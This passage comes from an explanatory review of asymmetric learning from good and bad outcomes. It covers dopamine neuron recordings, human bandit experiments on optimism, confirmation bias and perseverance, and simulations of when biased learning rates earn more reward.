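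When the researchers fitted the two-rate model to these choices, τ averaged about 0.48 in patients and 0.33 in healthy participants. Learners with these τ values would value the gamble at about 4.8 and 3.3 cents respectively. On this reading, the patients were close to neutral and the healthy participants were pessimistic, so the mutation removed a bias towards caution without making patients risk-seeking.

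The hot stove effect is a less likely explanation here than in many experiments, because participants regularly had to choose the risky symbol when it was the only option. Distorted rewards are harder to rule out, because the two-rate model fitted better than a distorted-reward model in 15 of the 26 participants, but in only 6 of the 13 patients. The link to the defect in rodents is an inference, since nobody measured the patients' synapses.

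### How background dopamine could bias learning

Romero Pinto and Uchida's model describes another way dopamine could produce optimism. It concerns tonic dopamine, the background level that changes over tens of seconds or minutes, rather than the brief bursts and dips. The table illustrates this using the binding strengths they assume and a standard formula for how dopamine binds to receptors. A burst triples the dopamine concentration and a dip cuts it to a third. The last column treats the change in each receptor's occupancy as a learning rate.

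| Background dopamine (nanomolar) | Extra D1 receptors filled by a burst | D2 receptors emptied by a dip | Implied τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | 21% | 0.28 |
| 100 | 14% | 14% | 0.50 |
| 200 | 21% | 8% | 0.72 |

With more background dopamine, D1 receptors become more sensitive to bursts and D2 receptors less sensitive to dips. The same signals from dopamine neurons could therefore make an animal optimistic or pessimistic, depending on the background level.

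Romero Pinto and Uchida tested the model on an earlier experiment in which researchers had destroyed the habenula, a small structure that inhibits dopamine neurons, in five mice and performed sham surgery on seven others. The mice with lesions came to lick more for odours that signalled an uncertain reward. The change grew over several sessions, as a learned bias would. Their dopamine neurons' response to the 50% odour was also above the midpoint of their responses to the 10% and 90% odours.

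The neurons' average τ did not change, though it should have risen if their own asymmetry had caused this optimism. Their resting firing rate did increase. When the researchers fed the recorded firing rates into a model of dopamine release and binding, it produced a similar optimistic bias, but they did not measure dopamine concentrations in the striatum. *Habenula–ventral tegmental area functional coupling and risk aversion in humans* (2025) explains the lesion's effect differently: without the habenula, disappointing outcomes cause weaker dips, so the animal learns less from them.

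A separate experiment gives more direct, causal evidence that disturbing dopamine can weaken learning from penalties. In *Disinhibition of ventral tegmental area during initial punishment learning*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) blocked inhibition in the VTA of rats that were starting to learn that an action could bring an electric shock. This left the rats insensitive to the punishment afterwards. Artificially activating their dopamine neurons had the same effect, but neither treatment did so later in training. However, the rats faced punishment rather than a choice between gambles.

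### Depression as a loss of optimistic neurons

In *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding* (2025), Botvinick, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues propose that depression silences mainly the optimistic dopamine neurons. Suppose a brain values a coin flip for 0 or 100 by averaging three predictions, 25, 50 and 75. Without the highest prediction, the average drops from 50 to 37.5, so the brain undervalues the gamble. In their simulations, removing optimistic predictors lowered the agent's value estimates, made it learn faster from losses than from gains, and made it prefer a sure 50 cents to an even chance of 1 dollar or nothing.

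The proposal is a theory with simulations but no new experimental data. It draws on experiments in which chronic mild stress silenced many dopamine neurons in rodents while the rest fired normally. Nobody has shown that the silenced neurons are mainly optimistic ones, and Botvinick and colleagues call this assumption the most speculative part of their theory. They also acknowledge that some experiments do not find greater risk aversion or weaker learning from rewards in depressed people.

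A selective loss of optimistic neurons could cause pessimism, and Romero Pinto and Uchida suggest that low background dopamine could have a similar effect. Recordings from stressed rodents could help separate the two explanations, because a selective loss of optimistic neurons would lower the average τ of those still active, while a fall in background dopamine need not change that average.

### Does dopamine signal prediction errors at all?

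All these interpretations assume that bursts and dips encode prediction errors, which some researchers dispute. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Communications*, Bakhurin and colleagues attribute dopamine activity to performance, meaning what the animal is doing at the time, rather than to learning. If they are right, a neuron's slopes may reflect how the mouse moves when it gets a large or small drop rather than how much it learns. The lick counts in the work by Dabney and colleagues partly answer this objection, because optimistic neurons were not associated with more licking. But licking is only one movement, and it was counted before the reward arrived.

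*Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (2023) presents a model in which animals adjust their behaviour directly, without first learning values, and dopamine sets how fast they do so. The model explained the mice's learning better than a value-learning model did. If the model is right, a dopamine neuron would signal a learning rate rather than the error that a learning rate multiplies, so the slopes of its responses could not be read as α+ and α−.

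Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, extend the idea of prediction errors beyond reward. In rats, dopamine release also tracked errors in predicting cues with no value, such as a neutral stimulus that followed another. Some of what looks like a response to reward may therefore be a response to any unexpected event.

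Other recent experiments support the standard theory. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) reports that artificially stimulating part of the striatum in mice produced the dopamine signals the theory predicts. In *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) let mice choose between actions whose only reward was stimulation of their dopamine neurons, together with a sound. This was enough to create signals in the striatum that tracked each action's value. Dopamine can therefore teach values, which is hard to explain if it only controls movement. But the stimulation was artificial, so the experiment doesn't show that natural bursts and dips are unequal in the way asymmetric learning requires.

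### From single cells to behaviour

The best-supported claim is that single neurons are asymmetric, because the asymmetry is repeatable and neurons with different asymmetries have different reversal points, as the theory predicts. As in a distributional agent, asymmetry in single neurons need not make the whole animal optimistic or pessimistic. In the experiment by Lowet and colleagues, for example, activity in the mice's striatum differed between sure and variable rewards, but the mice licked equally for both.

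The degree of asymmetry may vary across the dopamine system. Tsutsui-Kimura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020), in *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons*, recorded dopamine signals in three parts of the striatum in 22 mice. The signals followed prediction errors in all three, but those in the dorsolateral striatum, which is associated with habits, were shifted upwards and showed no dips after disappointing rewards. That region might learn mostly from good surprises, while others learn from both good and bad ones. Even where dips and bursts are balanced, background dopamine could bias what D1 and D2 cells learn from them.

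Behaviour in the Parkinson's and dystonia experiments is consistent with an imbalance in the whole system, but the researchers inferred the learning process from choices. A stronger test would connect neural activity to behaviour in the same animal. Dabney and colleagues suggest activating dopamine neurons with a particular level of optimism and checking whether the animal's expectations and sensitivity to risk change accordingly.

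## Do people learn more from good outcomes than bad ones?

In many simple learning games, people appear to learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones, but mainly when the outcomes follow from their own choices. Part of this apparent bias comes from a habit of repeating choices, which produces similar behaviour. But when people choose between a gamble and a sure payment, many appear to learn more from bad outcomes.

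### Learning rates and gambles

The brain-scanning experiment by Niv and colleagues connects the two learning rates most directly with risk. Its sixteen participants each made 30 choices between the sure 20 cents and the gamble for 0 or 40 cents. On 104 of the 234 trials only one machine was available, so people who disliked the risky machine still had to play it sometimes, which limited the hot stove effect. The researchers also arranged the payouts so that each block of eight plays of the risky machine included exactly four wins.

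Most participants preferred the sure 20 cents and a few preferred the gamble, although some changed their preference between sessions. The researchers estimated α+ and α− for each person and calculated (α− − α+)/(α− + α+). This measure equals 1 − 2τ, so it is positive for a pessimistic learner. It correlated at 0.90 with how often the person chose the sure payment.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers estimated the learning rates from the same choices the rates were meant to explain. The rival model, which attributed risk attitudes to distorted rewards, did just as well by this standard, as its extra parameter correlated at −0.91 with the same choices.

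The model fits and brain scans are stronger evidence. The two-rate model described the choices better than the rival model for 15 of the 16 participants. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, also provided a separate measure of how much each person valued a machine shown on its own. The higher this activity was for the sure machine relative to the risky one, the more often the person chose the sure machine. This suggests that the participants' caution came at least partly from the values they had learned.

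According to the two-rate account, these cautious people learned more from bad surprises, as did the healthy volunteers in the dystonia experiment. But in the best-known experiments on human learning rates, people learned more from good surprises.

### Higher learning rates for good outcomes

In *Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning*, Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues (2017) asked 50 people to choose repeatedly between pairs of unfamiliar symbols. Each symbol had either a 25% or a 75% chance of winning €0.50 and otherwise paid nothing. The average learning rates were 0.36 after good surprises and 0.22 after bad ones, which gives a τ of about 0.62. In a second experiment, with 35 people, the bad outcome was a loss of €0.50. The average rates were 0.45 and 0.18, which gives a τ of about 0.71.

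People varied widely around these averages. A model with a single learning rate better described the choices of half of the 50 participants in the first experiment. The other half had average rates of 0.27 for good surprises and 0.04 for bad ones, so they almost ignored bad surprises. A learner with those rates would eventually value a 25% chance of winning as if it were a 69% chance.

In one pair, both symbols won only 25% of the time, but the people who learned asymmetrically still settled on one symbol more firmly than other participants did. The two-rate model predicts this because an early win raises one symbol's value, later losses barely lower it, and the learner seldom goes back to the other symbol. When one symbol was better, the two groups chose it equally often.

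Every symbol in these games was a gamble, so the experiments measured learning rates but not how people choose between a gamble and a sure payment. This may also help explain why the results differ from those of Niv and colleagues. If someone dislikes gambles for any reason, such as a curved reward code, the dislike won't show in choices between similar gambles, but it can look like a higher α− when one option is a sure payment, as it did in Louie's simulations.

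### Confirmation bias

A win is good news about an option, but it can also be good news about the decision to choose it. Experimenters can't separate these effects if people see only the outcomes of the options they choose. In *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017) therefore had 20 people choose between two symbols and, after each choice, showed them what both had paid. People learned more from wins than from losses on the symbol they had chosen, but more from losses than from wins on the symbol they had declined. In both cases, they learned more from outcomes that suggested they had chosen well. If they had simply favoured good news, they would have learned more from wins on both symbols.

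Psychologists call this pattern confirmation bias. It fitted the choices much better than simple optimism did. The confirmation bias model, with one learning rate for outcomes that confirmed the choice and another for outcomes that contradicted it, scored 155 (lower is better). The optimism model, with one rate for all good surprises and another for all bad ones, scored 181, no better than the 179 of a model with a single rate.

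The two biases lead to different values. Suppose two machines each pay 0 or 100 with equal probability, and a player always chooses the same machine but sees what both pay. The larger learning rate is 0.3 and the smaller is 0.1.

| The player learns more from | Value of the chosen machine | Value of the declined machine |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (equal rates) | 50 | 50 |
| Good surprises | 75 | 75 |
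| Outcomes that confirm the choice | 75 | 25 |

Confirmation bias can therefore support either risk attitude. Suppose a player chooses between one of these machines and a sure 50, and sees what the machine pays even after declining it. A player who starts by gambling comes to value the machine at 75 and has reason to continue, while one who starts with the sure payment comes to value it at 25 and has reason to keep refusing it. The first player looks risk-seeking and the second risk-averse, even though they have the same learning rates.

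If the bias depends on confirming a choice, it should disappear when people have no choice. Valérian Chambon and colleagues tested this in 2020 with four experiments that compared free choices with imposed ones. Their paper, *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias*, reports that the bias appeared only with free choices, whether rewards were common or rare and whether people chose by acting or by holding back. Simple optimism doesn't explain this result, because a win is just as good when someone else picks the option.

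As an explanation, the researchers suggest that people interpret events differently depending on how controllable their surroundings seem, according to *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices*, a summary from the French university École normale supérieure (ENS). Palminteri and Lebreton (2022) similarly argue in *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* that the bias makes people overestimate their chances of choosing correctly and therefore expect too much reward.

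The bias made it harder to adapt when conditions changed. In one pair of symbols that Palminteri and colleagues used, one symbol won 83% of the time and the other 17%, but these odds swapped after 12 trials. People with a stronger bias then chose the newly better symbol less often. The correlation was −0.66 among people who saw only the outcome of the symbol they chose and −0.47 among those who saw the outcomes of both. In stable conditions, people with stronger and weaker biases did equally well.

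### Good and bad news about the future

Other research examines what people believe about their own futures. Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to estimate their chances of suffering misfortunes such as cancer or burglary. They then told each person how common the misfortune was among similar people and asked for a new estimate. People changed their estimates more when the news was better than they had expected than when it was worse.

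Shah and colleagues objected in 2016 that this method can make people look optimistic even if they reason without bias. One problem is deciding how surprising the news was. Suppose a woman believes that she has half the average risk of any illness. She thinks the average risk of one illness is 50%, so she puts her own at 25%. When she learns that the average is 20%, she lowers her estimate to 10%. For another illness, she thinks the average is 20% and puts her own risk at 10%, then learns that the average is 50% and raises her estimate to 25%.

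Both times she changes her estimate by 15 points, which is consistent with her beliefs. But an experimenter who compares the true average with her own risk would think she had received 5 points of good news in the first case and 40 points of bad news in the second, so she would seem to respond far more strongly to good news. With pleasant events, the same method would make her look pessimistic, because a lower number would then be bad news.

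Shah and colleagues found no evidence of optimistic updating in five experiments. Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that those experiments also had flaws, and that the bias reappeared after they corrected for the flaws. Slot-machine games avoid this problem because the experimenter controls every payout and the players have no personal information about the machines.

Lefebvre and colleagues designed their game partly to test whether optimism about the future comes from a more general learning bias, and they took their results as support for this idea. But the bias suggested by the later experiments, towards confirming one's own choices, wouldn't explain optimism about events people don't choose, such as getting cancer or being burgled. Either people have a second bias, or some of the optimism in the belief studies comes from the method.

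### What children expect

Most of these experiments infer beliefs from choices. In *Children are full of optimism, but those rose-tinted glasses are fading*, Habicht, Bowler and colleagues (2022) instead asked 99 young people what they expected. The participants pressed buttons to fuel a rocket that would reach a planet and collect between one and seven gold coins. Before each of 40 flights, they predicted how many coins they would find. They saw the number of coins even if the rocket failed to arrive, so they could still learn from failed flights.

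All age groups expected more coins than they found. Children aged 8 and 9 overestimated the most, and in the researchers' model this was because they learned less from worse-than-expected outcomes. High initial hopes are a less likely explanation, because the children became more optimistic during the game and the model estimated each child's starting expectation separately. But the group had only 27 children, and the researchers compared different children at each age instead of following the same ones as they grew up.

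These results look more like simple optimism than confirmation bias, because the number participants predicted didn't depend on a choice between options. A foraging game produced a similar result in adults. Dundon, Garrett and colleagues (2020), in *Sympathetic involvement in time-constrained sequential foraging*, had 20 people pilot a spaceship and decide which passing invaders to capture for fuel. Each capture took time, so players had to learn whether better targets were common enough to be worth waiting for.

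Half of the players began in a rich environment and moved to a poor one, where they should have become less selective. They captured only 40% of the moderately profitable invaders there, compared with 83% for players who began in the poor environment. In the rich environment, the order made no significant difference. The players therefore seemed to notice an improvement more quickly than a decline, as did participants in three earlier experiments by Garrett and Daw. A simple habit of repeating past decisions should have affected both groups, but with ten players in each, the experiment could have missed a small effect in the rich environment.

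### Starting expectations

Researchers who infer learning rates from choices also have to assume something about what people expected at the start. Palminteri and colleagues assumed that everyone expected 0 at first, the midpoint between winning and losing a point. If people start with lower expectations, an unbiased learner can look optimistic.

Suppose a player learns at a rate of 0.3 from both wins and losses, and expects a machine that pays 0 or 1 to pay 0.17 on average. A win would raise this estimate by about 0.25 and a loss would lower it by about 0.05. A researcher who assumed the player started at 0.5 would calculate a prediction error of 0.5 in size for either outcome. To explain the two changes, the researcher would need a learning rate of 0.5 for the win and 0.1 for the loss. If the player had started above 0.5, the researcher would have wrongly concluded that the player learned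 more from losses.

*The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry* tested this idea in two experiments with 28 and 30 people. In the first, the learning rates after good and bad surprises did not differ significantly when the researchers assumed that everyone's starting expectation was at the midpoint. When they estimated each person's starting expectation instead, the learning rate was higher after bad surprises, both in games with only gains and in games with only losses. The average starting expectation in the gain games was below the midpoint, at about 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the second experiment, where the chances of winning drifted over time, people also learned more from bad surprises.

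The result is not decisive, because none of the four models the researchers compared included perseverance, the habit of repeating choices. A player who starts out expecting very little gains a lot of confidence in a symbol after a win and loses little after a loss. That player is likely to keep choosing the first symbol that pays, so some of the very low starting expectations might reflect perseverance.

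Niv and colleagues had assumed that people's expectations started at 0, the worst possible payout in their game, which could have exaggerated learning from bad surprises. They repeated the analysis for the later trials, using the machines' true payoffs as starting values, and got similar results.

Starting expectations also differ between people. In *Optimism as a Prior Belief about the Probability of Future Reward*, people who scored higher on an optimism questionnaire began a learning game with higher expectations of reward (a correlation of 0.44). Some people who seem optimistic may therefore start with higher expectations but learn in the same way as everyone else.

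### Repeating a choice out of habit

Perseverance can look like asymmetric learning even if the starting expectations are right. Suppose two players each try machine A three times, winning once and then losing twice, and neither has tried machine B. Both started by valuing each machine at 0.5, and both use softmax choice with β = 5.

One player has no habit and learns with α+ = 0.4 and α− = 0.1. The other learns with both rates at 0.2 but becomes more inclined to choose A each time he chooses it. His habit adds 0.5 to β(V_A − V_B) after one choice of A, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three.

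| Latest outcome | Asymmetric player: value of A | Asymmetric player: chance of choosing A | Habitual player: value of A | Habitual player: chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 0.70 | 73% | 0.60 | 73% |
| First loss | 0.63 | 66% | 0.48 | 66% |
| Second loss | 0.57 | 58% | 0.38 | 57% |

If both players choose A again, the two models explain the choices almost equally well. But the asymmetric player still thinks A is better than B, while the habitual player now thinks A is worse and chooses it anyway. Asking the players how much they expect A to pay would reveal this difference.

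Katahira drew attention to this problem in 2018 and proposed a way to tell the two explanations apart from choices alone. If α+ = 0.4 and α− = 0.1, earlier outcomes keep 60% of their weight after a win and 90% after a loss, so they should influence choices less after a win. For a habitual player with equal learning rates, earlier outcomes keep the same share of their weight after a win as after a loss.

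In practice, asymmetric learning is harder to separate from perseveration, the tendency to repeat past choices. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025), in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, found that perseveration also affects behaviour that researchers had used as evidence of asymmetric learning. In their simulations, habitual players with equal learning rates developed a preference between two identical options and adapted slowly when the better option changed. Both patterns had seemed to support confirmation bias.

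People also differ in the direction of their habits. In *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis*, Colas, O'Doherty and Grafton (2024) found that some people tended to repeat earlier button presses whatever the rewards, but more tended to alternate. These tendencies varied between people about as much as their learning did. The task may have encouraged alternation, because good play required frequent switching.

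A group that tends to alternate between choices can still appear to have a confirmation bias on average. Vidal-Perez and colleagues simulated learners with equal learning rates and found that strong repeaters produced a large false confirmation bias, while strong alternators produced only a small false bias in the opposite direction.

### Fitting both explanations together

The natural solution is a model with two learning rates and a separate term for perseverance. Sugawara and Katahira reanalysed earlier data with such a model, and some reported biases were no longer statistically significant. In response, *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023) reported a larger reanalysis of nine experiments, with 363 people and 126,192 trials. Adding the perseverance term significantly reduced the confirmation bias, but the bias remained in most experiments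 and in the data as a whole.

Vidal-Perez and colleagues showed that even this combined model can indicate a bias that isn't there. They modeled each participant in ten published experiments as a habitual learner with equal learning rates. They simulated each of these learners 1,001 times and fitted the combined model to the simulated choices. The combined model indicated a confirmation bias in nearly all ten experiments, although none of the simulated learners had one.

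The main reason is a shortage of data. In one task design, the false bias remained significant until a simulated player had completed about 7,000 trials, but people in these experiments usually complete 200 to 400. Common statistical methods make the problem worse by assuming in advance that perseverance is probably weak, so some of the repetition is attributed to unequal learning rates instead.

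The researchers used the false biases from their simulations as a baseline for the biases measured in people. On this stricter test, people had a significant confirmation bias in five of the ten experiments when the measure was the difference between the two learning rates, and in four when it was the difference relative to their sum. The bias was significant on both measures in the experiment where Palminteri and colleagues showed both outcomes, but on neither in their experiment that showed only the chosen outcome. Across all ten experiments, the bias was still significant (P < 0.001).

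The evidence therefore supports a real but modest confirmation bias in groups of people, along with perseverance. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2025), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, also treat both as detectable in human learning and compare how useful they are. The strength of the bias is much harder to estimate for one person who has made a few hundred choices.

There may also be other explanations to rule out, such as forgetting. In the model that Kwon and colleagues found in 2026, unchosen options fade, which can make people repeat a choice because the alternatives seem to get worse. The experiments that compared confirmation bias with perseverance don't settle whether confirmation bias would also hold up in a comparison with this kind of forgetting.

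The bias also depends on the task, and it was absent when the experimenter imposed the choice. *Disinformation elicits learning biases* (2025), also by Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, adds that the reliability of feedback can affect how people learn from rewards. Researchers therefore can't assume that a person has the same pair of learning rates in every situation.

### Do learning rates predict who takes risks?

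A higher learning rate for good outcomes doesn't necessarily make a person seek risk. Vidal-Perez and colleagues simulated learners who chose between a safe option and a risky one with the same average payoff. Learners with a strong confirmation bias preferred the risky option, but those with a bias of about 0.1, roughly the average the researchers had estimated across the ten experiments, preferred the safe one. The hot stove effect probably outweighed such a small bias. Perseverance also favoured the safe option and could hide the effect of a real bias.

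This helps reconcile the experiments that seemed to disagree. People could learn slightly more from good outcomes and still avoid gambles, and researchers using a two-rate model could mistake that caution for a tendency to learn more from bad outcomes.

Risk-taking can also change from one moment to the next. Moeller, Grohn and colleagues (2021), in *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking*, start from a theory of the striatum in which a good surprise just before a choice makes a person more willing to take a risk, and a bad one makes them less willing. Their experiment supported a link between recent surprises and risk-seeking. Such an effect would influence the choice directly, even if the person's learned values stayed the same.

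None of these experiments measured people's learning rates in one task and used them to predict choices between sure payments and gambles in another. Niv and colleagues came closest, but they estimated participants' learning rates and risk attitudes from the same game. The correlation of 0.90 is therefore weak evidence of how the same people would respond to a different gamble, especially since some changed their preferences between sessions.

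The learning rates may be useful for ranking people, at least within a task, even if researchers can't tell whether the average person is optimistic or pessimistic. In *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry*, changing the assumption about starting expectations reversed the group's apparent bias. But the people with the highest learning rates under one assumption also tended to have the highest under the other, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.96.

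It is less clear that such a ranking would carry over to a different task. Jepma, Schaaf and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents*, gave 35 adults and 25 adolescents two learning tasks. In one, they estimated the average of a series of numbers, and their learning rates fell as they became more certain. In the other, they chose between two options, and their choices showed no evidence of the same learning process. Still, a measure from the estimation task helped explain why adolescents explored more in the choice task.

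A direct test would begin with a long game in which people learn from the outcomes of both the options they chose and the ones they didn't, and regularly report what they expect to win. Researchers would then use each person's learning rates to predict how often that person gambles in a new game, and check whether these predictions are more accurate than ones based on the person's tendency to repeat choices and starting expectations.

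## When does asymmetric learning earn more reward?

Unequal learning rates give an agent the wrong values for gambles, but the agent can still earn more reward than one with accurate values. This can happen when the agent sometimes picks the worse option by accident and its biased values exaggerate the difference between the options. The same bias reduces its reward when it chooses between a gamble and a sure payment.

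### Widening the gap between two options

In *Adaptive properties of differential learning rates for positive and negative outcomes*, Cazé and van der Meer (2010) compared three simulated learners: an optimistic one that learned more from good surprises, a pessimistic one that learned more from bad surprises, and one that learned equally from both. When the two options gave a reward 10% and 20% of the time, the optimistic learner earned the most. When they gave a reward 80% and 90% of the time, the pessimistic learner did. Cazé and van der Meer published a fuller analysis in 2013.

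The formula for an asymmetric learner's long-run values explains the reversal. The table assumes a prize of 1 and a fourfold difference between the learning rates.

| Learning rates | Value of 10% option | Value of 20% option | Gap | Value of 80% option | Value of 90% option | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α+ four times α− | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Equal | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
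| α− four times α+ | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.19 |

A softmax agent picks the better option more often when the gap is wider. With β = 5 and the values in the table, the optimistic agent picks the 20% option over the 10% option 72% of the time, compared with 62% for the agent with equal rates and 54% for the pessimistic one. In 100 choices, the optimistic agent would win about 17.2 prizes, slightly more than the 16.2 for the agent with equal rates and 15.4 for the pessimistic one.

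The bias can't widen the gap between every pair of options because every value has to lie between 0 and 1. Optimism spreads low values apart as it raises them toward the middle of the range, but it squeezes high values together near the top. For the 10% and 20% options, the gap is widest when α+ is six times α−, which gives values of 0.4 and 0.6. A higher ratio narrows the gap, and above 36 the gap is smaller than the true one. For options that pay off 40% and 60% of the time, equal learning rates give the widest gap.

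Cazé and van der Meer found the same pattern with ε-greedy choice, in which the gap between the options' estimated values doesn't affect how often the agent picks at random. They point out that accurate estimates of similar options are close together, so lucky or unlucky payouts keep changing which option the agent prefers.

An agent entering a new environment usually doesn't know whether rewards there are scarce or plentiful, so it can't tell which bias it needs. Confirmation bias can avoid this problem if the agent also sees the reward that the declined option would have given.

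### The benefits of confirmation bias

Suppose an agent learns four times as fast from outcomes that confirm its choice as from those that contradict it, and it nearly always picks the better option. When choosing between the 20% and 10% options, it values them at about 0.50 and 0.03. When choosing between the 90% and 80% options, it values them at 0.97 and 0.50. The gap is about 0.47 in both cases because the bias raises the value of the chosen option and lowers the value of the other.

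Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022), in *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much reward asymmetric learning earns. Their simulated agents chose between two options for between 4 and 1,024 rounds and saw the outcomes of both options each round. The researchers tried 45 pairs of winning probabilities and every combination of two learning rates from 0.05 to 0.95, in steps of 0.05. In some simulations the probabilities stayed fixed, and in others they swapped once, swapped three times or drifted.

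The table compares the best biased agent with one that accurately averages every payout it has seen, over 1,024 rounds with fixed odds. The smaller learning rate was always 0.05.

| Consistency of choice | Best learning rate for confirming outcomes | Reward compared with accurate averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the higher value | 0.10 | About 0.2% lower |
| β = 10 | 0.15 | 1.6% higher |
| β = 5 | 0.30 | 4.6% higher |
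| β = 3.3 | 0.35 | 5.5% higher |

The agent needed more bias when its choices were noisier. These figures are an upper bound on the benefit of bias, because the researchers tried all the learning rates and then selected the best ones for each level of noise. The benefit disappears when choices become almost random, because the agent barely uses the values it has learned. There was also no benefit in the shortest games.

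Too much bias can trap an agent in a false belief. If the agent with the fourfold bias happens to settle on the 10% option, it comes to value that option at 0.31 and the 20% option at 0.06, so it sees no reason to switch. Lefebvre and colleagues derived the point at which this becomes possible for an agent that always picks the option it values more:

critical ratio of learning rates = √(odds of winning on the better option / odds of winning on the worse option)

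The odds of a payout are 1:4 for the 20% option and 1:9 for the 10% option. These odds differ by a factor of 2.25, so the critical ratio is √2.25 = 1.5. When the options are more similar, a smaller bias is enough to get the agent stuck, but the mistake also loses less reward. A run of unusual payouts can correct the mistake, though this may take a long time. In one simulation with options that paid off 40% and 60% of the time, a strongly biased agent stayed mistaken for about 500 rounds.

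Biased agents also decide faster in a model where an agent gathers evidence until it favours one option strongly enough, because a wider gap gets it to that point sooner. In this model, even a bias severe enough to reduce accuracy increased the reward per unit of time, because the agent moved on quickly from its mistakes. Lefebvre and colleagues caution that this may hold only where penalties are small relative to rewards.

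People's learning rates look roughly suited to such tasks. Lefebvre and colleagues simulated the earlier experiment by Palminteri and colleagues using each participant's own level of noise, and found that most participants had learning rates close to the most rewarding combination. *Confirmation bias optimizes reward learning* (2021) also uses data from people and artificial agents to argue that the bias counteracts noise. However, the noise levels and learning rates were estimated from the same few hundred choices, and perseverance, a habit of repeating choices, can make the bias look larger than it is. Perseverance might also protect an agent from noise, but Lefebvre and colleagues did not compare its effect with that of the bias.

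The explanation is weaker when people see only the outcome of the option they chose. Confirmation bias then has the same effect as optimism, which reduces earnings when rewards are plentiful. Yet people have similar learning rates whether rewards are scarce or plentiful. Either they don't adjust their learning to maximise reward, or the bias has some other benefit. *Ambiguity and confirmation bias in reward learning* suggests a benefit when outcomes are ambiguous, because a learner then needs its earlier beliefs to interpret them.

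### Which learning rates evolve?

The simulations described so far used prizes of a fixed size. In *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, Homma and Takezawa (2024) instead gave agents tasks with two options that differed in both the average and the range of their payoffs. The agents inherited α+, α− and β, started with a value of 0 for every option, and saw only the outcomes of their own choices. After 500 choices per task, agents with higher average payoffs were more likely to have offspring, which inherited their settings with small random changes.

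In the first set of simulations, each population of 10,000 agents faced a single task for 5,000 generations. When the safer option gave more reward on average, α− evolved to be larger than α+, which made the agents risk-averse. When the riskier option gave more, α+ usually became larger, which made them risk-seeking.

In the second set, populations of 1,000 agents each faced four tasks. If the riskier option was better in at least one task, α+ was larger than α− on average. In populations that faced both tasks where the riskier option was better and tasks where it was worse, the average α− fell to between 0.13 and 0.32. These agents were good at finding the better option in both kinds of task, so their optimistic learning did not make them take every gamble.

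The hot stove effect explains much of this. Agents with almost any learning rates found the safer option when it was better, but a high α− often made them avoid the riskier option even when that was better. A low α− therefore helped in tasks where the riskier option was better and did little harm in the others.

Homma and Takezawa then had the evolved agents choose between a safer and a riskier option with the same average payoff. When the average was positive, the largest group of agents almost always chose the safer option and the second largest almost always chose the riskier one. When the average was negative, more agents took risks. The values an agent learns in the long run can't explain this change, because optimistic learning overvalues the riskier option in both cases.

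Starting values can probably make the same pair of learning rates produce caution with gains and risk-taking with losses, while they still affect the agent's estimates. If those estimates start at 0, a safe option that pays around 20 beats its estimate, and the agent may keep choosing it. If both options lose money, each one falls short of its estimate, which drives the agent to try the other.

Agents with a single evolved learning rate earned almost as much as agents with two and showed a similar difference between gains and losses, so the simulations don't show that evolution needed two rates. Homma and Takezawa suggest that the tasks may have been too simple to reveal an advantage, or that animals have two rates for biological reasons unrelated to performance. Adding an inherited tendency to repeat choices did not remove the optimistic asymmetry.

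### Adjusting dopamine to the environment

An agent could also keep its learning rules fixed and change how it uses what it has learned. Jaskir and Frank (2023), in *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency for learning*, propose that dopamine does this in the brain. Their model, OpAL*, stores two strengths for each action. G represents the D1 pathway, which promotes the action, and N the opposing D2 pathway. In simplified form, a prediction error δ changes them as follows:

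G ← G + αGδ

N ← N − αNδ

Each change is proportional to the current strength, so consistent surprises have a growing effect. At a learning rate of 0.5, three good surprises of 0.5 in a row raise G from 1 to 1.25, then 1.56, then 1.95. As a result, G best distinguishes options that often pay off, and N best distinguishes those that rarely do.

When choosing, the agent scores each action as

β(1 + ρ)G − β(1 − ρ)N

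where ρ stands for the dopamine level. The model keeps a running estimate of how often its choices are rewarded, whichever actions it takes. Once it is confident that the rate is above 50%, it raises ρ and relies more on G. Once it is confident that the rate is below 50%, it lowers ρ and relies more on N.

This result can be reconciled with Cazé and van der Meer's finding that optimism helps when rewards are scarce, because the two models separate poor options in different ways. A two-rate learner's values for poor options are crowded near zero, and optimism spreads them out. In OpAL*, N grows fastest for the options that disappoint most often, so giving N more weight separates the poor options.

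Poor environments are particularly hard for ordinary learners. If an agent starts by valuing every option at 0.5, trying an option that pays off 30% of the time will usually lower its value, often below that of a worse option the agent has hardly tried. The agent keeps switching until it has sampled every option. With options that pay off 80% and 70% of the time, it can settle on the better one early without learning an accurate value for the other.

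Jaskir and Frank tested OpAL* on both kinds of environment, with up to six options. Across a wide range of settings, it generally learned better than a version with constant dopamine and a version without the multiplication by current strength. In poor environments, its advantage over the constant-dopamine version roughly doubled as the number of options rose from two to six. OpAL* also outperformed Q-learning and an algorithm that adds a bonus for unfamiliar options, even when each competitor had its best settings.

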